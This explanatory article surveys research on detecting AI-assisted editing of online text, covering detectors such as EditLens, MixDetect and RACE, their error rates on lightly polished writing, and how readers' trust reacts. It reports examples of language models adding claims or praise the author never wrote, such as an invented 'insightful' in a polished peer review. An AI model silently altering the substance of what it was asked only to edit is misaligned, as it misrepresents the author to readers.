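# Detecting AI-assisted editing in online writing, and how readers react when they suspect it

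## What AI-assisted editing is and why it raises two questions

AI-assisted editing means using a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to change text that a person has already written. A forum member who asks a model to fix the typos in a comment is doing it, and so is a manager who has one rewrite nearly every sentence of a rough LinkedIn post. AI-generated text, by contrast, is text that a model writes from a prompt, without a human draft.

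AI-assisted editing raises two questions about online writing. The first is whether software or readers can recognise the editing in the finished text. The second is what readers think of an author when they suspect the editing, are told about it, or don't notice it. The questions are separate because a reader may distrust a post that no model edited and trust one that a model reworded throughout.

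A language model generates text in pieces about a word long, computing each one from the instruction, the draft and the new version so far. When someone asks a chatbot to edit a passage, the model therefore writes the whole passage again, copying some parts of the draft and changing others. Even a request to fix one comma can lead to changes in other words, and the extent of the changes depends largely on what the person asked for.

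### One paragraph, three edits

The example here is an invented post from a home heating forum. "Flow temperature" is the temperature of the water that a heat pump sends to the radiators.

> Ive had the heat pump for two winters now and honestly its fine, but the installer set the flow temperature to 55 and nobody told me you can lower it. In november I turned it down to 42 and the bill for that month was 130 euro, it was 180 the year before. House is just as warm, only the bathroom is a bit cold in the mornings. So before you complain about your heat pump check that setting.

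If the writer asks a model only to fix the mistakes, the result might be:

> I've had the heat pump for two winters now and honestly it's fine, but the installer set the flow temperature to 55 and nobody told me you can lower it. In November I turned it down to 42 and the bill for that month was 130 euros; it was 180 the year before. The house is just as warm, only the bathroom is a bit cold in the mornings. So before you complain about your heat pump, check that setting.

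If the writer asks for a polish:

> I've had my heat pump for two winters, and overall I'm happy with it. The installer set the flow temperature to 55°C, though, and no one mentioned that I could lower it. When I turned it down to 42°C in November, my bill for the month was €130, down from €180 the year before. The house is just as warm, apart from a slightly chilly bathroom in the mornings. If your heat pump is disappointing, I'd check that setting first.

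And if the writer has the model boil the post down to its main points and write it afresh from those:

> Before you give up on your heat pump, check one setting. Many installers leave the flow temperature at 55°C, which is higher than most homes need. I lowered mine to 42°C and cut my monthly bill by nearly 30%, with no loss of comfort. It's a small change that makes a real difference.

The corrected version differs from the draft in eight small places. The polished version keeps every fact but makes the verdict warmer, changing "honestly its fine" to "overall I'm happy with it". The rewrite adds claims the writer never made about what many installers do and what most homes need, and it replaces the cold bathroom with "no loss of comfort".

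Small shifts of this kind turn up in real edits too. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) includes a referee's report on a scientific paper beside its AI-polished version. The referee had written that the paper "provides an interesting analysis", which the model changed to "presents a thorough and insightful analysis". The referee called the analysis "quite thorough" one sentence later, so the model moved that compliment forward, but it made up "insightful".

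*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) divides AI involvement into four stages. At stage 1, a person uses AI only before writing, for ideas or an outline. At stage 2, a model changes the form of a human draft, as in the corrected and polished heat-pump posts. At stage 3, the model adds content of its own, as in the rewritten post. At stage 4, it expands a minimal prompt, such as "write a post about heat pump settings", into a full post.

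The same researchers tested how different requests change a text, using six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020. They had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma3:4b, edit each post under four different instructions. Across eight measures, mostly of length and layout, "Refine this post" changed the posts by about 10% on average, while a request that also asked for one new idea changed them by about 56%. Over all 48 edited versions, word count rose by 42% and paragraph count by 92%, but the variety of vocabulary hardly changed. The shortest post, two sentences long, changed the most. These averages are rough because they come from only six posts, but they suggest that much of what a model adds to a LinkedIn post is length and white space.

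Researchers use a number called edit magnitude to measure how far an edited text has moved from its draft. It runs from 0 for an untouched text towards 1 for one that is very far from the original. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared texts on 14 measures of style and found that edited texts stayed close to their human originals. A classifier with three labels mistook them for human writing far more often than for generated text. These results suggest that the scale does not track a steady shift from human to machine style, with edited text in the middle.

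### Two kinds of mixed text

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) divides text produced by both a human and a machine into two kinds, heterogeneous and homogeneous. (Most of the team works at Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors.) In heterogeneous text, each passage has a single author. Suppose the heat-pump owner posts the original paragraph and has a model write a second one on where to find the setting. The boundary falls between the two paragraphs, and anyone who knew how the post was written could mark every word as human or machine.

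In homogeneous text, the model has reworded what the person wrote, so the text can't be divided into human and AI parts. In the polished post, for example, "slightly chilly bathroom" is the owner's complaint in the model's words. Thai and colleagues point out that authorship would still be mixed even if a model replaced every word with a synonym.

Which kind of mixture results depends on how people use the tool. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) recorded 99 people writing more than 350 texts in an editor where the model could continue a text or revise a selected part of it. Continuation tends towards the first kind of mixture and revision towards the second. The researchers could use the logs to label each word as human, AI or mixed in origin, but even this full record did not settle what counts as "AI-generated", because the same text with the same history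 counts under one definition but not another. A rule about who produced the wording would cover the polished heat-pump post, while a rule about where the claims came from would cover the rewrite but not the polished post. Forum rules differ on whether the wording or the claims matter.

It also matters whether the person or the model wrote first. AI-edited human text is a person's writing revised by a model, while human-edited AI text is a model's writing revised by a person, so its claims as well as its phrasing may come from the model. The order can make a measurable difference to the text. *MixDetect* (2026), a tool that scores texts for AI editing, gave people's first drafts and their own second drafts the same average score, 0.011, while AI-edited versions of the same drafts averaged 0.594. When people edited AI text, the score went down.

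In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions as a rating, as bullet points and as a full paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then turned one of these into a finished paragraph, which the participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. An author who approves an AI-edited text may therefore have only glanced at it.

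### How common it is

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, classified a sample of messages sent up to July 2025. About two-thirds of the messages about writing asked ChatGPT to modify text that the user supplied. That share overstates editing, because it includes translation and critique, and the text need not be the user's own work. Requests to edit or critique a text made up a little over a third of writing requests (10.6% of all messages, compared with 28.1% for all writing).

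Newer figures also suggest that editing is a common use of AI. In *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Counts, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft classified 175,274 prompts sent to the company's M365 Copilot Chat during one week in February 2026, and almost a quarter were requests to edit text. In an earlier series, the broader category of refining content rose from under 22% of prompts in June 2025 to 28.5% in September. Students show a similar preference in *Think Before You Accept* (2026). Of the 59 essay drafts they said they had written with AI, 39 involved AI to improve the writing, six to generate part of the essay and two to generate all of it. The number of AI users has also grown, to more than 1 billion for ChatGPT alone, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

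Office prompts and student essays differ from forum posts, though. Joos and colleagues searched 544,445 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 for requests to rework an existing social media post and found 53. That is a minimum, because they counted a conversation only when a keyword filter and a classifying model agreed, and the data are old, but it is still a very small number.

Studies of published text give larger figures, but most count edited and generated writing together. *r/ADHD* (2026) sampled 100 posts a year from Reddit's ADHD forum. The detector flagged none up to 2023, six in 2024 and 21 in 2025 (seven as mixed and 14 as AI). Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), two of whom were at the company Artificial Societies, used the EditLens software to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 2025 and 2026 in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*. The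 average was 0.504 on a scale from 0 to 1, but posts from before ChatGPT averaged 0.390, so the score can't be read as the share of LinkedIn that AI wrote.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10% of 10,000 English web pages from July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), estimated about 24% of all pages in August 2026. Pew reported what one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for detectors' false positives and false negatives and excluded very short pages. Such choices can change the estimate a great deal. All four studies of published text also rely on software from one firm, Pangram. Only Visokay and colleagues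 added a second detector from elsewhere, and only for English.

### Flags, beliefs and a common argument

A detector is software that gives a text a score or label for AI involvement, using only the text itself. The threshold is the score above which a text counts as flagged; the Pew Research Center team set theirs at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A false positive is a flag on a text that should not be flagged under the rule being applied, such as the roughly 1% of pages from before ChatGPT that Pew's detector flagged. The base rate is the share of AI-written or AI-edited texts among all the texts checked. The lower the base rate, the larger the share of flags that are false.

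Readers have no detection score to rely on. Suspicion is a reader's belief, right or wrong, that AI was used on a text, formed without anyone saying so. Disclosure is a statement by the author or publisher that AI was used. A label is a mark about AI use that a platform attaches to a text, whether or not the author agrees. Any of these may cause a trust penalty, which is a drop in trust in the author while the text stays the same. The text must stay the same because comparing the raw heat-pump post with the polished one, while telling readers about the polishing, would mix the effect of better prose with the damage to the author's reputation.

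People who advise against AI editing often argue that it will cost a writer the trust of readers. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Readers notice AI-assisted editing, or someone tells them of it.
2. Noticing it, or hearing of it, lowers their trust in the author.
3. The loss applies to editing and not only to AI-generated text.
4. The loss outweighs what the author gains from better prose.

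The conclusion needs all four. For the first, counting suspicious readers is not enough, because some of them would have suspected the unedited draft too. Only the extra suspicion that editing causes counts against editing. The third is easy to take for granted, but telling readers "AI wrote this" is different from telling them "AI fixed my grammar", and an experiment with the first message does not settle how people respond to the second.

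The fourth premise is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of readers who notice or learn of the editing, *L* the average trust they lose, and *G* the average trust that better prose gains among all readers. Editing then reduces trust in the author overall only if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, better prose raises trust by 0.2 points and discovery lowers it by a full point. The author then loses trust overall only if more than one reader in five finds out. Open disclosure brings *p* close to 1, so a loss of just 0.3 points would be enough to outweigh the gain.

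## How software estimates the amount of AI editing

Early AI detectors classified texts as either human or AI. Their developers trained them on human writing and on text that models had generated from prompts. AI-edited text fits neither category. The polished heat-pump post, for example, presents the owner's facts in a model's wording, so either label would be misleading.

Whether a detector flags an AI-edited text depends on the traces it relies on. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, a Boston University study from August 2026, compared a simple classifier built on measures of style with a small version of EditLens. Both could tell human from generated text with over 93% accuracy. On texts in which a model had changed 60–80% of the words, the style classifier flagged 32% as AI and EditLens flagged 94%.

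Two-way detectors also make lenient rules hard to apply. A teacher who allows AI proofreading but bans AI-written essays needs a threshold between the two. Thai and colleagues used APT-Eval, a set of human texts that models had polished to different degrees, to test the two-way detector Pangram sold at the time. Nearly all the scores fell close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold within the middle of the scale would change few verdicts. Some detectors add a third label for mixed text, but it covers both a corrected comma and a complete rewrite.

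### How EditLens works

EditLens estimates how much an AI model changed a text. Thai and colleagues, most of them Pangram staff, published it in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Pangram now uses the method in its commercial detector.

The EditLens team collected human texts from before the release of large language models in 2022, including product reviews, news articles, educational web pages and short stories from Reddit. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, edit the texts using 303 instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to "Make this more memorable and quotable". The same models also wrote a counterpart to each human text from scratch. The training set held 60,000 texts, of which 22,381 were edited. Only 400 of the edited texts came from grammar instructions, so EditLens learned almost entirely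 from edits heavier than proofreading.

Because the team had both the original and the edited version, it could calculate how far each text had moved. It tried two measures.

The first uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If **a** is the list for the original and **b** the list for the edited version, the cosine distance between them is

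cosine distance = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. Correcting the spelling of the heat-pump post would hardly change its embedding, while the claims about "most homes" would change it more.

The other measure, soft n-grams, works on short phrases. The software lists every phrase of certain lengths in both texts and checks, for each phrase in the edited text, whether the original has one with a similar meaning. The amount of change is

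change = 1 − (phrases in the edited text with a close match in the original) / (all phrases in the edited text)

If 150 of 200 phrases have a match, the change is 0.25. "Slightly chilly bathroom" could count as a match for "the bathroom is a bit cold", although the words differ. "Higher than most homes need" has no match. The measure cannot detect deletions. If a model's only edit were to cut the sentence about the cold bathroom, every remaining phrase would have a match and the change would be 0.

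To test whether these measures match human judgement, the team recruited three people who deal with AI text daily. For each of 100 human texts, each person saw the original beside two AI-edited versions and chose the version with more AI editing, or called a tie. The researchers kept both versions within 15 words of the original's length so that length would not reveal the answer. They then treated each measure as a fourth judge and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Without ties, alpha was 0.67 with cosine distance and 0.66 with soft n-grams; with ties, it was between 0.48 and 0.55. This is moderate agreement, and some of it is among the three people, because alpha pools all four judges.

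Next, the team set two cut-offs. Below a cosine distance of 0.03 (0.06 for soft n-grams), an edit counts as no edit. The researchers picked these values by reading examples and deciding which edits were so small that the authorship was still entirely human. Above 0.15 (0.72 for soft n-grams), a text counts as fully AI-generated. Between the cut-offs the scale is linear:

score = (distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

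A cosine distance of 0.09 therefore becomes a score of 0.5. The cut-offs are choices about what to call editing. With these cut-offs, texts in which a model fixed a typo score 0, and some texts that began as a person's draft score 1.

A teacher or moderator has only the finished text, so in the last step the team trained language models to predict the score from the edited version alone. The best version is built on Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. It divides the scale into four bands, estimates a probability for each, and averages the midpoints of the bands, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.1 × 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.45.

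Software can estimate the amount of AI editing without the original text only because editing leaves traces. In the Boston University study, "notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited texts as in human ones, and "consequently" about 21 times as often.

### How well EditLens does

Thai and colleagues tested how well EditLens and five other detectors sorted 6,000 texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a detector's labels that are right with the share of the relevant texts that it finds. A perfect score is 100.

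| Detector | Human | AI-edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens (cosine version) | 90.4 | 86.8 | 94.1 |
| GPTZero | 77.3 | 50.9 | 89.8 |
| Pangram (two-way detector) | 76.4 | 43.2 | 89.0 |
| DetectAIve | 79.9 | 61.5 | 16.1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.1 | 61.0 | 84.4 |
| Binoculars | 54.7 | 37.4 | 58.4 |

The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram recognised generated text well but did badly on edited text. DetectAIve and Fast-DetectGPT did better on edited text, but each failed badly on another class. EditLens had an advantage in this comparison because the test texts came from the same kinds of sources and the same three models as its training texts, though the editing instructions were new.

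The detector scored lower on text unlike its training data. Its average F1 over the three classes was 90.4 on the ordinary test. It fell to 86.6 on emails from the company Enron, a kind of writing absent from the training data, and to 85.0 on texts from Llama 3.3, a model not used in training.

Pangram has released EditLens models along with the data and code, so outsiders can run their own tests. *MixDetect* evaluated a smaller public version with thresholds fixed in advance. The model's average F1 was 88.1 on the EditLens test set but only 67.4 on the Enron emails. Some of that drop may come from the model's size, but most people can run only the smaller versions.

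The Boston University study ran a larger test on 273,420 texts that three open models had edited. It used a 3-billion-parameter version of EditLens and divided the scores into human, edited and generated zones, with the boundaries that worked best on its own test data. Even with boundaries tuned this way, only 68% of the edited texts landed in the edited zone. The errors depended on how heavy the edit was. When the models were asked to fix spelling, grammar and punctuation, 42% of the texts scored as human. When they were asked to improve clarity, 38% scored as fully generated.

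Scores also depended on which model did the editing. All three models edited the same drafts with the same instructions, but 40% of the texts edited by Llama scored in the generated zone, compared with 12% of those edited by GPT-OSS. Llama may have changed more of the text, or its style may be easier to recognise.

In a smaller test, Thai and colleagues applied nine ready-made commands from the widely used writing assistant Grammarly to 197 human texts, producing 1,768 edited versions. "Fix any mistakes" got the lowest scores, and "Summarize" and "Make it more detailed" got the highest. The researchers also calculated the distances between the originals and the edited versions directly, and the same commands had the smallest and largest distances. Pangram repeated the test with its commercial detector, Pangram 3.0, and got the same result. The ranking is sensible, but it is based on averages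 over many texts, and a forum moderator usually has only one text to judge.

### Which words changed, and how much

A single score does not show where in a text the editing happened. *MixDetect*, from September 2026, splits it into two numbers. Edit scope, *Q*, is the share of words that the editing affected. Edit intensity, *M*, is how much those words changed on average. The overall edit magnitude is their product:

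*S* = *QM*

Suppose a model lightly rephrases 80 words of a 100-word post, so that *Q* = 0.8 and *M* = 0.2. In another 100-word post, it replaces only 20 words, but with something quite different, so that *Q* = 0.2 and *M* = 0.8. *S* is 0.16 for both posts, so it can't distinguish them. Readers might well care, though, that the first author got help with phrasing throughout, while the second may have let the model add a claim.

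To create training data, the researchers lined up each original with its edited version. They first matched identical stretches, then paired the remaining words by similarity of meaning, keeping them in order. A word kept from the original counts as unedited. A replacement gets an intensity between 0 and 1, depending on how far its meaning in context is from that of the word it replaced. A word with no partner in the original counts as an insertion and gets an intensity of 1.

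In the heat-pump post, the owner wrote "House is just as warm, only the bathroom is a bit cold in the mornings", and the corrected version begins with "The house". In the new sentence, 15 of the 16 words are unchanged and one is an insertion, so *Q* = 1/16, *M* = 1 and *S* is about 0.06. The small scope keeps the total low, but the intensity is at its maximum even though the edit only added an article. Deleted words get no label, so if the model had only cut the part about the cold bathroom, *S* would be 0, as with soft n-grams.

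MixDetect then learns to predict both numbers for every word from the edited text alone. On the EditLens test set, its AUROC for finding edited words was 0.885, meaning that a randomly chosen edited word gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unedited one 88.5% of the time. That figure pools words from all the texts, so it also reflects how well the software tells texts apart. Finding the edited words within a single text was harder. On a related measure, average precision, MixDetect scored 0.835 with all words pooled and 0.679 when calculated text by text.

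Intensity was harder to predict than scope. Over whole texts, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.878 for scope and 0.640 for intensity. For replaced words, the correlation for intensity was only 0.384. A version that predicted one combined number per word was better at picking out edited words (0.945) than the version that estimated scope and intensity separately.

The split still gives some insight into how models edit. On APT-Eval, requests for heavier polishing raised *Q* steadily and left *M* almost level, so a model given a stronger instruction mostly changes more words rather than changing each one more drastically. In the Grammarly texts, the command to paraphrase raised *M* by a relatively large amount, while the commands to add detail or description raised *Q* the most.

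MixDetect's overall scores correlate at 0.913 with those of EditLens. But MixDetect was trained on the EditLens training data and would pick up many of the same tendencies, so the correlation is weaker support for either tool than it looks.

### Who wrote the first version

EditLens and MixDetect estimate how much AI editing a text contains. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, introduces RACE, a detector that tries to work out who did what. It separates a text's creator, who supplies the content and logical order, from its editor, who controls the wording. This gives four classes: human text, human text polished by a model, generated text, and generated text that a person or tool reworked to look human. The distinction matters because many institutions accept polishing but forbid disguising generated text.

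RACE assumes that an editor changes the words of a text more than its structure, so it uses the structure as evidence about the creator and the individual clauses as evidence about the editor. It cuts the text into short units, mostly clauses, and labels how they relate, for example as contrast, cause or elaboration. In the heat-pump draft, "but the installer set the flow temperature to 55" contrasts with "honestly its fine". These relations form a tree. A neural network passes information along the branches, with different rules for different relations, and classifies the text from what arrives at the root.

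Li and colleagues checked the idea on HART, a collection of 16,000 texts. Human texts had more attribution (saying who said something) and more relations of time, while generated texts had more elaboration and cause. Polishing human texts left much of their mix of relations unchanged. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix, human texts and their polished versions scored 0.92 on average, while human and generated texts scored 0.84. That gap is small compared with the variation within each group, which was about 0.1.

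Li and colleagues set the threshold for each class so that RACE would wrongly assign at most 1% of texts from other classes to it. RACE then recognised 99% of human texts, 84% of polished texts, 74% of generated texts and 75% of disguised texts. Its average was 83%, compared with 80% for the best of the 12 competitors. When the researchers trained RACE on three kinds of writing and tested it on a fourth, the average fell to 76% for scientific abstracts, 60% for essays, 44% for news and 31% for creative writing. The models used to produce the texts, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also long out of date. The researchers advise against acting on RACE's results without a manual check.

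The scheme itself makes the rewritten heat-pump post hard to classify. The creator's role includes both the content and its order. The owner supplied the main points, but the model supplied the order, the wording and two new claims, so neither quite fits that role.

### What a score means

No detector can recover the original from the finished text, because many originals could have led to it. The polished heat-pump post might have started as the rough draft. It might have started as a nearly identical text in which a model changed two words, or the owner might have typed it exactly as it stands. The best that EditLens can do, as Thai and colleagues set out in their formulas, is to estimate the average change over all these possibilities. If *Y* is the finished text, *X* the unknown original and Δ the amount of change, the ideal score for a text *y* is

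*f*(*y*) = E[Δ(*X*, *y*) | *Y* = *y*]

In words, the score is the change one would expect given this text.

Suppose a site has 1,000 posts and a model edited 100 of them. One in ten of the edited posts reads like the polished heat-pump post, as does one in a hundred of the others, so 10 edited posts and 9 unedited ones read this way. If the editing changed each of the 10 by 0.6, the expected change for a post of this kind is 10 × 0.6 / 19, or about 0.32, even though 10 of the posts changed by 0.6 and the other 9 didn't change at all.

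The expected change also depends on how common AI editing is. If models had edited 700 of the 1,000 posts, 70 edited and 3 unedited posts would be of this kind, and the expected change for the same text would be 70 × 0.6 / 73, or about 0.58. A detector's scores reflect the mix of texts it was trained on. Models had edited or generated 69% of the EditLens training set, so its scores will tend to be too high on a site where few people use AI.

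A score is also not the percentage of a text that AI wrote. In December 2025, Pangram (2025) replaced its two-way verdict with four labels: fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated. For version 3.3, from May 2026, Pangram (2026) rescaled the underlying score so that the labels change at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The same score can mean different things in different versions. The Decoder reported that the company admits the boundaries are "more of an art than a science". It also reported that free users saw lightly assisted text as "Human" and moderately assisted text as "AI-generated", so they still got a two-way verdict.

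Version 3.1 of the detector also accepts only texts of at least 75 words (Pangram, 2026), and the EditLens training texts were at least that long. The owner's draft has 79 words, but the rewritten version, which the model changed most, has 53. Many forum comments are even shorter.

The hardest case is a person who writes like a model. If the owner had typed the polished post herself, without any help, EditLens would give it the same score as the edited one, because the two texts are identical and the software receives nothing else. Every detector that works from the text alone has this limit, and more training data would not remove it. Distinguishing the two cases would require other evidence, such as saved drafts.

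Some people write in ways that the software scores as AI-edited even when they use no AI. The LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT that Wu and colleagues scored averaged well above 0, so something in the way people write on LinkedIn resembles what the software learned to treat as editing. Pangram's notes on version 3.3 list fewer false positives on non-native English writing among its improvements, which implies that earlier versions flagged more of it. The human texts in the EditLens training set predate 2022, so the software had no examples from people who have picked up phrases from years of reading chatbot output.

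*MixDetect* compared first and second drafts and found that people's own revisions left the score unchanged. This suggests that careful rewriting does not by itself look like AI editing, but the result doesn't help a writer whose first draft already reads like a model's. The *MixDetect* team warns against using its estimates as the only basis for high-stakes decisions about a person.

A low score doesn't prove that a text was written without AI. EditLens deliberately scores the smallest edits as zero, and in the Boston University test, 42% of the texts that models had corrected for spelling and grammar scored as human. Someone who used AI only to fix typos will therefore often get the same result as someone who never used it.

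## How often detectors misjudge edited text

If the heat-pump owner posts her paragraph after a model has fixed eight small mistakes in it, a detector might flag the post. The flag would be a false positive on a forum that allows AI proofreading but correct on one that forbids any use of AI, where a detector that let the post through would have missed a violation.

An error rate for edited text means little without a rule for which texts a detector should flag. If software flags 65% of lightly polished texts, its false positive rate is 65% under a rule that those texts should pass, and its miss rate is 35% under a rule that they should be flagged. The flag rate, the share of texts of one kind that a detector flags, is the same under either rule.

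### Flag rates after light polishing

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, built the APT-Eval collection to measure how often detectors flag human writing that AI has polished. They started with 300 texts that people wrote before language models came into wide use, 50 each of blog posts, emails, news articles, game reviews, scientific abstracts and speeches. Each of five models, all since superseded, polished every text in 11 ways. Four instructions specified a degree of polishing, from "extremely minor" to "major", and the other seven a percentage of words to change, from 1% to 75%. The researchers discarded versions whose meaning had drifted too far from the original. That left 14,413 polished versions, which with the originals made about 14,700 texts.

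They ran twelve detectors on the collection, setting each one's threshold to best separate the 300 originals from 300 AI-generated texts. The table shows how often the three commercial detectors flagged human texts before and after "extremely minor" polishing by Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

| Detector | Untouched originals | After "extremely minor" polishing |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroGPT | 4% | 32% |
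| Pangram | 0% | 43% |
| GPTZero | 8% | 65% |

In Saha and Feizi's study, detectors flagged an average of 45% of texts minimally polished by Llama 2, compared with 25% to 32% for the other four models. Saha and Feizi think newer models may write more like people. They point out that a student who polishes an essay with Llama 2 could be flagged while a classmate who uses a newer model is not.

Pangram's best threshold was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 43% includes any text that scored just above 0.01. Many people would read a score that low as a verdict of "human".

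Many of the detectors hardly distinguished minor from major polishing. This finding matters more than the first for forums that allow proofreading but forbid rewriting. RoBERTa-large flagged 48% of texts after minor polishing and 52% after major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the AI was asked to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when it was asked to change 75%. The detector had flagged 6% of the unedited originals, so it barely detected the editing. Several detectors even flagged fewer texts after major polishing than after extremely minor polishing.

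### The edit requested and the edit made

APT-Eval labels each text by the edit the researchers requested, which isn't always the edit the model made. If a model told to make "extremely minor" changes rewords whole sentences, a flag on the result is weak evidence of how the detector handles light editing.

Saha and Feizi published average measurements of the actual change for two of the five models. One measure is the Jaccard distance, which compares the sets of different words in two texts:

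Jaccard distance = 1 − (words that appear in both texts) / (words that appear in either text)

If a model replaces one word in a ten-word sentence without repetitions, the two versions share 9 of their 11 distinct words, so the distance between them is 2/11, or about 0.18. After "extremely minor" polishing, the average distance was 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 70B. If the models only swapped words, these averages would mean that GPT-4o replaced about one word in nine and Llama 3.1 about one in twenty. Most people would accept replacing one word in twenty as light editing, but replacing one in nine goes beyond proofreading.

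One blog post in the collection, about a week of watching films, shows what such an edit looks like. GPT-4o added commas and capital letters, as a proofreader would, but it also put the film titles between asterisks, which chatbots use to mark italics. DeepSeek-V3 did the same and joined two clauses with a long dash. Marks like these might reveal an edit that changes almost nothing else, although the study did not test what the detectors responded to.

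The 65% figure comes from Llama 2. The filter for changes in meaning removed 104 of its 300 "extremely minor" versions, compared with three of GPT-4o's, so Llama 2 probably changed many of the remaining texts more than the label suggests.

The percentage labels can also overstate how much of a text was changed. When asked to change 75% of the words, GPT-4o produced an average distance of only 0.42, which corresponds to changing roughly a quarter of the words. Some detectors gave similar results for "1%" and "75%" partly because the texts differed less than their labels did.

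But the objection does not account for the finding about minor and major polishing. The average distance between the original texts and GPT-4o's versions rose from 0.20 after extremely minor polishing to 0.62 after major polishing, so a detector that responded to the amount of editing should have flagged far more of the heavily polished texts.

Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues ran a similar test in November 2025, described in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*. They asked ten models to polish 400 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier, changing 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the text. They had no automated access to the commercial detectors, so they ran 100 of the articles and their polished versions through them by hand. Originality.AI recognised 92% of the unedited articles as human, but only 12% after Mistral or Gemma-3 was asked to change 10%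 of the text.

That drop of 80 points depends heavily on the model that did the polishing. When Claude Sonnet 4 polished the articles under the same request, Originality.AI still recognised 90% of them as human. Gemma-3 changed the text much more, which explains some of the difference. On average, its versions shared only 45% of their distinct words with the originals, far from a 10% edit, while Claude's shared 89%. The researchers say that Gemma-3 did not do minor polishing.

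The amount of rewording doesn't fully explain the differences in detection. Mistral and Llama 4 both kept about 65% of the distinct words, yet Originality.AI recognised 12% of Mistral's versions and 71% of Llama 4's. The detector may have learned the style of some models better than that of others. Oddly, its results for the 10% and 25% requests were identical for each of the ten models, even where the measured change was much larger at 25%. The figures come from 100 articles checked by hand, so they suggest a serious problem in Arabic but aren't precise rates.

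ZeroGPT wrongly flagged 38% of the Arabic articles before they were polished, so the study provides little evidence of how much polishing adds to its errors.

### Newer detectors on edited text

APT-Eval is from February 2025, and developers have since trained detectors on edited text. *SnapJudge* (October 2026) introduces a detector for scientific writing and compares it with others on the APT-Eval texts. The table shows the share of texts that each detector flagged.

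| Detector | Extremely minor polishing | Minor polishing | Major polishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens (Llama version) | 7.8% | 12.9% | 65.1% |
| EditLens (RoBERTa version) | 2.6% | 3.0% | 26.0% |
| SnapJudge | 2.9% | 3.2% | 40.8% |
| Binoculars | 4.6% | 6.4% | 18.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

EditLens flagged major polishing about eight times as often as extremely minor polishing. Fast-DetectGPT could not distinguish the two here either. Its flag rates are lower than in Saha and Feizi's test, which suggests that the newer comparison used stricter thresholds, so the figures aren't directly comparable. EditLens's ability to separate light from heavy polishing is still a clear improvement, and it suits a forum that allows light editing. A forum that forbids all AI use would miss more than 90% of the extremely minor edits with any of these detectors.

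Detectors still flag many texts with heavier edits. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts and ran the results through Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, with a threshold of 0.5. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the versions that Gemini had refined, and GPTZero flagged 38%. When Gemini instead wrote a new abstract from the article, the rates were 97% and 84%.

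The researchers describe the refined abstracts as a stand-in for the AI help that many guidelines allow. Their instruction asked for better prose that sounded more human, with at least some changes, and it did not limit the model to grammar. The result is therefore closer to the polished heat-pump post than to the corrected one, and the 64% should not be read as a flag rate for proofreading. They also calculated the error rate both ways from the same scores: if refining is legitimate, Pangram wrongly flagged 64% of the refined abstracts, and if it isn't, Pangram missed 36%. (Pangram let the team use its software, though it had no part in the study as an author.)

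Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of refined abstracts it flagged from 85% to 80%, among those from 2023–2025. An institution that wants to allow refining but catch generated text can't do so by adjusting the threshold.

Tools that disguise AI text can make some detectors miss most of it, so a detector's failure to flag a text is weak evidence that the writer worked without AI.

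### Near-zero errors on unaided writing

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports much lower error rates. It tested three commercial detectors and an older open one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels. Four models wrote a counterpart to each passage. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.AI flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the generated passages, depending on the model that wrote them. The two University of Chicago researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

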